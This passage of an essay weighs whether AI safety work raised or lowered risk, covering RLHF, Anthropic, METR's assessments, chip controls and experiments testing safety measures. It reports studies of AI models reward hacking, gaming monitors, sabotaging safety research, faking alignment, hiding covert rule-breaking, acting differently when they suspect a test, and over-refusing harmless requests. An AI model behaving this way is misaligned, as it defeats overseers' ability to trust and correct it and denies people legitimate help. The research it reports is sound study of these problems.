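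In February 2023, Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). He wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The tweet was partly a jab, since Yudkowsky was by then one of Altman's fiercest critics. But it fits the emails, and there isn't much doubt that the warnings influenced the founders of both companies.

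Accounts differ on how much this sped up AI. On one account, it made a large difference. Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not offer the public a chatbot until 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had become a sensation. Without a rival, Google might have continued to move slowly. On another account, the warnings influenced who built advanced AI but had little effect on when it was built. Google started its main deep learning team in 2011 and Facebook started one in 2013, both for ordinary commercial reasons. Google researchers with no particular interest in superintelligence also invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

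A third possibility is that the warnings lowered the risk, because otherwise people who had never heard the argument would have built the same technology. In 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of three oil companies probably would not have signed something similar about oil in the industry's early days. But signing required little of them, and their companies have all kept building more powerful AI systems.

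Google's internal plans from 2021 and 2022 would help decide between these accounts. If managers had already scheduled a public chatbot for 2023, OpenAI brought the boom forward by months at most, but it may have been years if they had shelved the idea indefinitely. Someone would still have to judge whether that lost time mattered more than having leaders who at least know the argument for existential risk.

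Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Karnofsky then ran, took a more deliberate gamble in 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. But OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which would make the grant over a fifth of its donations. The grant was much smaller than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019, but it may have helped OpenAI survive long enough to attract that investment.

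The grant's influence through the board is easier to follow, since the board's most dramatic decision is public. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other members voted to remove Altman. He was back within five days, and three of those four soon left the board. The board evidently had less power than its legal authority suggested. That counts against the grant's plan to reduce risk through the board, but it doesn't show whether the grant raised or lowered the risk. To judge that, it would help to know what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI in his four years there, and whether OpenAI would have run short of money without the grant. He may have changed little, and OpenAI may have had enough money anyway, in which case the most criticised grant in the field had little effect on the risk.

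### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The argument about RLHF is the most quantitative of these disputes, largely because Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has tried to estimate how much harm he did. He worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He didn't think it would solve alignment, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of what an AI does, and an AI could behave well until it was in a position to do damage. But most researchers he spoke to at the time thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical for much more mundane reasons. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study how it fails and develop something better.

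Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well enough to be commercially useful. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later. Critics asked whether a safety technique had set off the AI boom.

Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and so brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He argued that safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, and that most of them aren't trying to make it faster.

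Christiano also doubted that avoiding RLHF would have gained much useful time. He thinks people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, and he expects most of the valuable safety work to come once researchers have systems close to the dangerous ones. In his view, these effects cancel most of the benefit of a delay. A commenter asked why anyone should expect a world with more advanced AI to be better at alignment, when reckless people will have the same tools. Christiano's argument depends on careful people making better use of the later period than reckless people do, which may be right, but nothing about RLHF itself shows it.

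Another commenter estimated a far larger acceleration. The commenter thought ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano at first found this implausible. He changed his mind on learning that the commenter put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that such an increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that without the ChatGPT release it would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter thought the $10 billion would speed up AI progress three to five times as much as the same amount of ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

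The disagreement arose partly because the estimates were for different things. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own work, while the estimate of weeks is for a product that also had a free, convenient interface and a stronger underlying model. Neither figure is very large. Multiplying one or two weeks by three to five gives a speed-up of three to ten weeks. If a year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, as in McAleese's rough estimate, losing ten weeks raises the risk by about 0.2 points and losing four days raises it by 0.01. The commenter also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race itself much worse, which this calculation leaves out.

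To decide how much of the weeks belongs to RLHF, one has to know what OpenAI would have used instead. Christiano thought that imitation learning, which trains a model on good examples written by people, would have worked nearly as well. There is some evidence to go on:

- OpenAI trained one of its models, text-davinci-002, without the full RLHF method and its successor, text-davinci-003, with it. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, including the data.
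- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed its early users in February 2023 by insulting and threatening some of them. The commenter believed that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was commercially useless. This would be strong evidence that RLHF mattered, but the account of how Microsoft trained Sydney was an outsider's guess.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thinks Christiano only partly faced up to what he had done. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Nielsen argues that practical alignment work speeds up AI a great deal because it makes AI attractive to customers, investors and governments. He compares this work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without that mechanism, bombs would explode at random, so nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear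 threat. Nielsen thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

Microsoft's chatbot Sydney is a problem for this argument. Its bad behavior made front pages, but Microsoft limited the length of its conversations and kept it running. Nielsen also compares ChatGPT with a chatbot that nobody had managed to control, but companies that wanted customers would probably have found a cruder way to control one.

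Nielsen describes a dilemma in which doing alignment work hastens dangerous systems and not doing it gives up the chance of building safe ones. He doesn't conclude that people should give up the work. In a later talk, *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), he says the main danger is the power that superintelligence gives people, whether or not it escapes control. Which danger people fear most matters more to the RLHF dispute than the number of weeks lost. Someone who mainly fears AI that disobeys can weigh the value of a better-understood training method against the lost time, but that value is much smaller for someone who mainly fears what people will do with obedient AI.

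OpenAI could answer part of this question from its own records by comparing how many users stayed with versions of the same model trained in different ways. The benefit of RLHF is harder to measure. Christiano points out that several more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques as RLHF. Whether RLHF reduced risk by 0.01 or 0.2 percentage points depends on whether any of these proposals end up working on systems that could cause a catastrophe.

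### Anthropic at the frontier

In 2021 Amodei and others left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction and approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. The case for Anthropic rests partly on Karnofsky's view that safety-minded people would slow AI only slightly by staying away, and partly on what a leading company can do that outsiders can't. He told 80,000 Hours that such a company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, make rivals behave better by attracting the staff who care about safety, and tell the world what the most powerful models can do. He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted if it dropped out.

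There is a little early evidence on whether past efforts raised or lowered the risk. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and, by its own account, held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within the next nine months. They may have been copying Anthropic, or all three may have been responding to the same pressure from governments and outside researchers. Staff discussions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind during the drafting would be good evidence of which explanation is right, but they aren't public.

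In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if adequate safety measures were not in place, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports. Critics attribute the change to commercial pressure, but it also follows from Karnofsky's argument that if rivals would carry on regardless, a lone pause would reduce Anthropic's influence and delay dangerous AI only a little. But this reasoning applies to any promise that would set a safety-minded company back against its rivals, and it applies most strongly when the race is closest. If rivals adopted the pledge because Anthropic did, they may also follow Anthropic in dropping it.

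The best evidence about Anthropic's speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from the companies. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and employees. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of plausible values as 1.3 to 3 times. METR's central measurement was a combined benchmark index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that figure.

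METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident about that.

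None of this shows how fast AI would be improving if Anthropic didn't exist, because METR compared the company with its own past. Since AI itself seems to cause most of the acceleration, and Anthropic's rivals have capable AI too, they may be speeding up for the same reason. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier progress was understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. A Karnofsky supporter could read the 1.4 as a sign that the whole industry is accelerating, but the figure is also compatible with a critic's reply that Anthropic leads the industry and is causing its rivals to speed up.

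Outsiders can't investigate much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving other developers a road map. The redactions are a reasonable precaution against capability spillover, but they also hide from the public much of the evidence on whether Anthropic is making the race faster.

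METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that July was low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR thought the public version of the report understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. Anthropic did inform the world, one of Karnofsky's three hopes, by giving METR access, but METR had to correct what the company had said about itself.

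On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has used safety as a brand, weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute; Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner; and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of building AI faster.

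The range of signatories is impressive, but it limits what we can learn about risk from the statement. Soares thinks that racing to superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Verdon wants AI to advance faster, so he is very unlikely to have signed because Anthropic speeds it up. They can agree that the company doesn't live up to its reputation without agreeing on whether the world would be safer without it. Some signatories also run or helped to found competing AI businesses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to WSVN's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon was in a position to know about the companies' priorities, but working at Anthropic gave him no special insight into what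 its rivals would do without it.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The closest thing to an answer is a 30 November essay by Amodei, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development. He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't. But he wants the industry to slow down, and he announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks.

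Six weeks is a short delay at the current pace. Even if it halted all progress at the company, which it doesn't, a year at twice the old speed would still bring about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate. The delay is more interesting as a test of Karnofsky's prediction. If rivals use the six weeks to get ahead, that supports the view that restraint by one company achieves little. If they wait as well, Anthropic has more influence than its critics think, and its earlier decisions to press ahead look harder to excuse. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had already supported Amodei's call in September for a voluntary slowdown, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Their support differs from the delight Karnofsky expected, though it requires no sacrifice until a company slows down.

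### American limits on chip sales to China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials cited concerns about military use and surveillance. Anyone judging the controls' effect on existential risk has to weigh the American lead they might preserve against the boost they might give Chinese chip makers.

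The export controls have made chips scarcer in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips, and had never been money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its AI chips that year. Unlike Kessler, Liang had no interest in making the policy look successful.

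Scarcer chips didn't keep DeepSeek far behind. It trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the original US export controls, and could sell it in China until the Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023. So DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about the controls than people often suppose. It might show that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to be efficient, or that the original rules still let China buy powerful chips.

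The size of China's national chip fund is a rough check on whether the controls also strengthened the country's own chip industry. The government raised about 139 billion yuan for the fund in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. If the third had also grown by 47%, it would have been about 300 billion yuan. By that estimate, the controls account for the other 44 billion, or about $6 billion.

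This estimate is weak because the earlier trend may itself be a reaction to American pressure. By 2019 the United States had already imposed sanctions on two Chinese technology companies, ZTE and Huawei. With a baseline of zero growth, the controls appear responsible for 140 billion yuan. But if the government would have spent the money anyway, because it wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, the figure could be zero. This supports Toner's observation that each side of the debate assumes the size of the boost.

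A recent change in American policy could produce better evidence. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a far more powerful chip than it had previously allowed, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. If Chinese companies buy H200s in large numbers and Huawei's orders fall, then the controls had been creating much of Huawei's market. If Huawei's orders hold up, it will be unclear whether the controls had helped Huawei. Demand for Chinese chips may never have depended on the controls, or the controls may have convinced Beijing for good that it can't rely on American suppliers. The second explanation is quite plausible, because when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it.

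Even if someone established that the controls had set China back by a year, the effect on existential risk would still depend on whether American companies used that year to work on safety or to get further ahead. The pace at Anthropic so far suggests that at least one of them has mostly done the latter.

### Side effects and net effects

The first three of these four cases belong largely to one chain of events. Warnings about superintelligence helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Christiano developed RLHF there, and Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of a simulation. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, and Amodei left to found Anthropic. If the founders of OpenAI had never met, most of this would have gone differently. Because the three cases are connected, they are weaker evidence about safety work in general than three unrelated failures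 would be.

Also, people argue about these cases because something dramatic happened. A safety team that talked its employer out of a reckless decision in 2019 would have left little to write about, so nobody can tell from famous cases how often safety work goes wrong.

The cases show that side effects can be large. Mint puts Anthropic's value at its stock market debut at about $1.5 trillion, and the company exists in good part because its founders were worried about AI. But showing that such worry raised the risk on balance would require estimating what it prevented as well as what it sped up, and nobody has a good estimate of what it prevented in any of the four cases.

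## Do safety measures work in the predicted direction when they can be tested?

Researchers can test experimentally how a safety measure changes the behaviour of today's AI models, though not whether it prevents a catastrophe. They can train one copy of a model with the measure and another without it, then give both the same test. No such comparison exists for OpenAI or Anthropic, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without them.

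All the experiment yields, however, is a better or worse test score. A better score means a lower risk of catastrophe only if four further things are true:

1. The test measures the trait it is meant to measure, such as honesty.
2. The improvement persists in stronger models and through later training.
3. Developers adopt the method.
4. Developers don't offset the gain by taking more risk elsewhere.

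### Measures that worked as intended

One of the clearest recent successes comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents researched how to fix ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents at a time worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, training for about half an hour on a single chip in each attempt.

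The agents had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which drops to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

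To check that the agents hadn't just trained models to pass particular tests, the researchers hid one benchmark per failure from them. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all the audits that tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement didn't generalise.

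The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures the humans tackled. The comparison favored the agents because they could make about 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't revise their ideas. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of those attempts produced a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

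In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, partly succeeded in stopping two of OpenAI's models from doing things covertly, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. They taught the models written principles against such behaviour and trained them to think about the principles before acting. The models then acted covertly much less often, even in situations unlike those in training, though they still did so occasionally.

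But the models also became more likely to remark in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that models act covertly less often when they believe they are being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. Recent models often suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic report in which such suspicion seemed to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because of such suspicion.

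### Measures with unexpected effects

When training accidentally rewards a model for cheating, explicitly asking it to cheat during training can reduce how much it learns to cheat, even though the obvious remedy is to tell it not to. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four settings by asking for the bad behaviour, such as code that passes the given test cases but fails on anything else. The models learned less of the bad behaviour and lost little useful ability. A likely reason is that the request teaches the model to cheat when asked, instead of to cheat in general.

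In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar result for a more worrying problem. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by gaming the training signal, which is known as reward hacking. Once the model learned to do this, it also began misbehaving in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging safety research and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers told the model during training that gaming the tasks was acceptable, it still gamed them, but most of the other misbehaviour didn't appear.

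Remedies like this can also hide a problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. This training alone makes the model behave badly on unrelated topics too, for instance by praising Nazis. Mixing in harmless conversations seemed to fix this. When flawed code made up 20% of the training examples, GPT-4o gave bad answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers like code, the rate rose to 22.3%.

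Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in inoculation. Prompts that resembled the one used in training could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but still present, when a model trained on its own outputs, as Anthropic's probably did. The researchers still think these remedies may be worth using, because the remedies often reduce bad behaviour even when such cues are present. But a developer who runs only the standard tests could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

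A safety method can reduce one kind of misbehaviour and increase another. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when somebody rephrases a question or adds a misleading hint. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. In one version, they paired a plain question with one that invited misbehaviour and trained the model to process both alike. Reward hacking fell in all 20 runs, by 55 percentage points on average. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 19 points on average.

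Africa and Mani think that consistency training strengthens whatever a model already does reliably. Their sycophantic models consistently praised and agreed, whereas their reward-hacking models used many different tricks. Earlier researchers had used the same method to *reduce* sycophancy in ordinary chat models, which usually give honest answers to plain questions. So the method helped or did harm depending on how the model behaved beforehand, but a developer can easily find out which by testing the model again after training.

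### Stories about dangerous AI

Some researchers worry that public warnings could also teach AI models the behavior they describe. Models learn from what people write, and people have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive or overthrow humans.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The third learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly when facing high-stakes decisions. The fourth had the same mix, except that the AI systems in its invented documents behaved well. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 situations. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the new system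 loyal to the developers or to the AI that designed it. The invented documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions, and the researchers used the rest to test whether any effect generalised.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
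| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the model behave better, which supports the worry that warnings about AI make models behave worse. However, the filter removed far more than warnings, so this result doesn't show how much harm the warnings did. Adding stories of bad behaviour made only a small difference, and none in situations the stories didn't cover. Adding stories of good behaviour had a much larger effect, which extended to situations those stories didn't cover.

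The researchers then gave all four models the further training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Surprisingly, the model with extra stories of bad behaviour now made fewer bad choices than the model with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour is may be easier to train away from it. But the effect of the stories depended partly on timing. In some versions where they came only near the end of the first stage of training, the harm lasted.

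The researchers trained each version only once, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. Even if the effect is real, it is a weak reason to stop warning people about AI. One more warning makes little difference to a model already trained on thousands, and developers could apparently more than offset the warnings' effect by adding a small amount of text about AI behaving well.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

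A higher score on a safety test may only show that a model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to check for this systematically. They used principal component analysis to combine the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

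| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
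| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its better scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better:

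0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24.

The first model scores better only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

A trait that correlates highly with capability can still be important. It is good if models become more truthful as they become more capable, but safety researchers then have less reason to work on truthfulness, because it would improve anyway. Such an improvement also doesn't mean that the overall risk is falling, since the same models learn more about biological weapons. The correlations are calculated across different models, so they don't show why a particular score went up. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself and checking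 separately that its capabilities hadn't fallen. They didn't check whether the safety training had raised any capabilities, so their results don't rule out capability spillover.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but tests of the same safety trait often didn't. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

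The disagreement may mean that some of the tests are bad, or that words like "bias" and "safety" cover several different things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) supports the second explanation, at least for the eight benchmarks it covers. Across 134 models, three separate abilities accounted for 77% of the variation in results, while a single "safety" ability accounted for 47%. If safety has several parts, a model can improve on one and get worse on another. For example, Desai and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

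Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark called R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. About 52.7% of them are. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. R-Judge combines those two figures into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

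2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

This beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The safest of 18 models on that measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish between an agent that refuses a harmful task and one that tries and fails. If a weak model looks safe because it is incompetent, a more capable successor could look much worse even if it attempts harmful tasks no more often.

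### From a better score to a lower risk

The evidence that improvements persist is mixed. Chen and colleagues' methods worked on models several times larger, though still far smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training. In their early trial closer to commercial practice, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

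In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training could undo an improvement. Like Tice and colleagues, they gave models documents meant to shape their behaviour. The models had to choose ships for trading runs in an invented world. Some read about dispatchers who followed a fair charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximised profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the same ship was both the most profitable and the best under the charter. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

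The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed so that the correct answer was the profitable ship instead of the one the charter required. The models then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, they still answered questions about the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who only asked about their values would not have noticed the change.

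The gains that Tice and colleagues found, by contrast, largely survived further training. This may be because their later training didn't push against what the models had learned, whereas Baines and colleagues designed theirs to do so. If that is the reason, Baines and colleagues' more pessimistic result is probably the better guide to commercial training, which often rewards a model for getting a task done, when sometimes the easiest way to do that is to break a rule. Their setting was artificial, however.

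An effect can also reverse in a larger model. Africa and Mani ran most of their experiments on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, where consistency training tended to reduce reward hacking. With 70 billion parameters, the training tended to increase it. They ran each experiment at this size only once, so the reversal could be chance, but it is a good reason to repeat safety tests on the model a company plans to release.

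Developers do adopt some of these methods. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation in training its commercial models, and RLHF became standard across the industry. A method's effect on performance probably matters a great deal. Companies need less persuading when a safety method also improves their product, but adding stories of well-behaved AI lowered the models' average score on ordinary capability tests by two to four percentage points, which a company in a close race might refuse to accept.

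These experiments test how models respond to training, so they can't show whether developers offset the gain through risk compensation, such as by releasing models sooner or dropping other precautions after good safety results. Testing that would require comparing companies' decisions before and after such results, and most of the relevant records are private.

This gap matters because a company reacts to the score, whether or not the model has become safer. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a method's improvement is genuine and lasting, in which case it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. Otherwise, the reassured company releases something more dangerous and the risk rises. The method breaks even if that rise is 0.15 points. If the chance of a genuine improvement is two in three, it breaks even at a rise of 0.6 points. Better tests can therefore change a method's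 expected effect from harmful to helpful, even if the method stays the same.

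## How far can intuition be trusted about systems no one has seen before?

Most decisions about AI risk rest on somebody's judgment. A grantmaker can't rerun history or test a law or a new company in a laboratory, so she asks whether the project seems likely to help. Rob Wiblin's confidence that alignment work will look helpful in a few decades is one such judgment. Judgments like these are excellent in some professions and nearly worthless in others, and psychologists know a fair amount about why.

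### When intuition deserves trust

DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their intuition about an action when they understand how it produces its consequences and have a record of success in similar cases. Someone about to eat a sandwich meets both conditions. She knows roughly what bread and cheese do inside a body, and she has eaten thousands of sandwiches without harm, so she needn't consider every way this one could kill her.

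Sandwiches, too, could carry a danger that nobody has thought of, but a long record of eating them safely is good evidence that it is small, at least if it doesn't change over time. If each sandwich is fatal with probability *p*, the chance that people eat *n* of them without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After a million harmless sandwiches, people can therefore be fairly sure that *p* is below three in a million. There is no such record for the arrival of superintelligence, which nobody has yet lived through, so the formula sets no limit on its danger.

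In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a person who has had enough practice and good enough feedback to learn them. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed, although Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition misleads people and Klein had spent his studying experts who use it well.

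Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions. Some could recognise a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found that they were relying on a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. So an intuition can be sound even if the person who has it can't justify it, and it would be unfair to dismiss AI researchers' hunches merely because they are hunches.

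Political experts making long-term forecasts don't meet these conditions. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the forecasts of highly educated specialists were no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts. They point out that the twentieth century would surely have been very different, in ways nobody can specify, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

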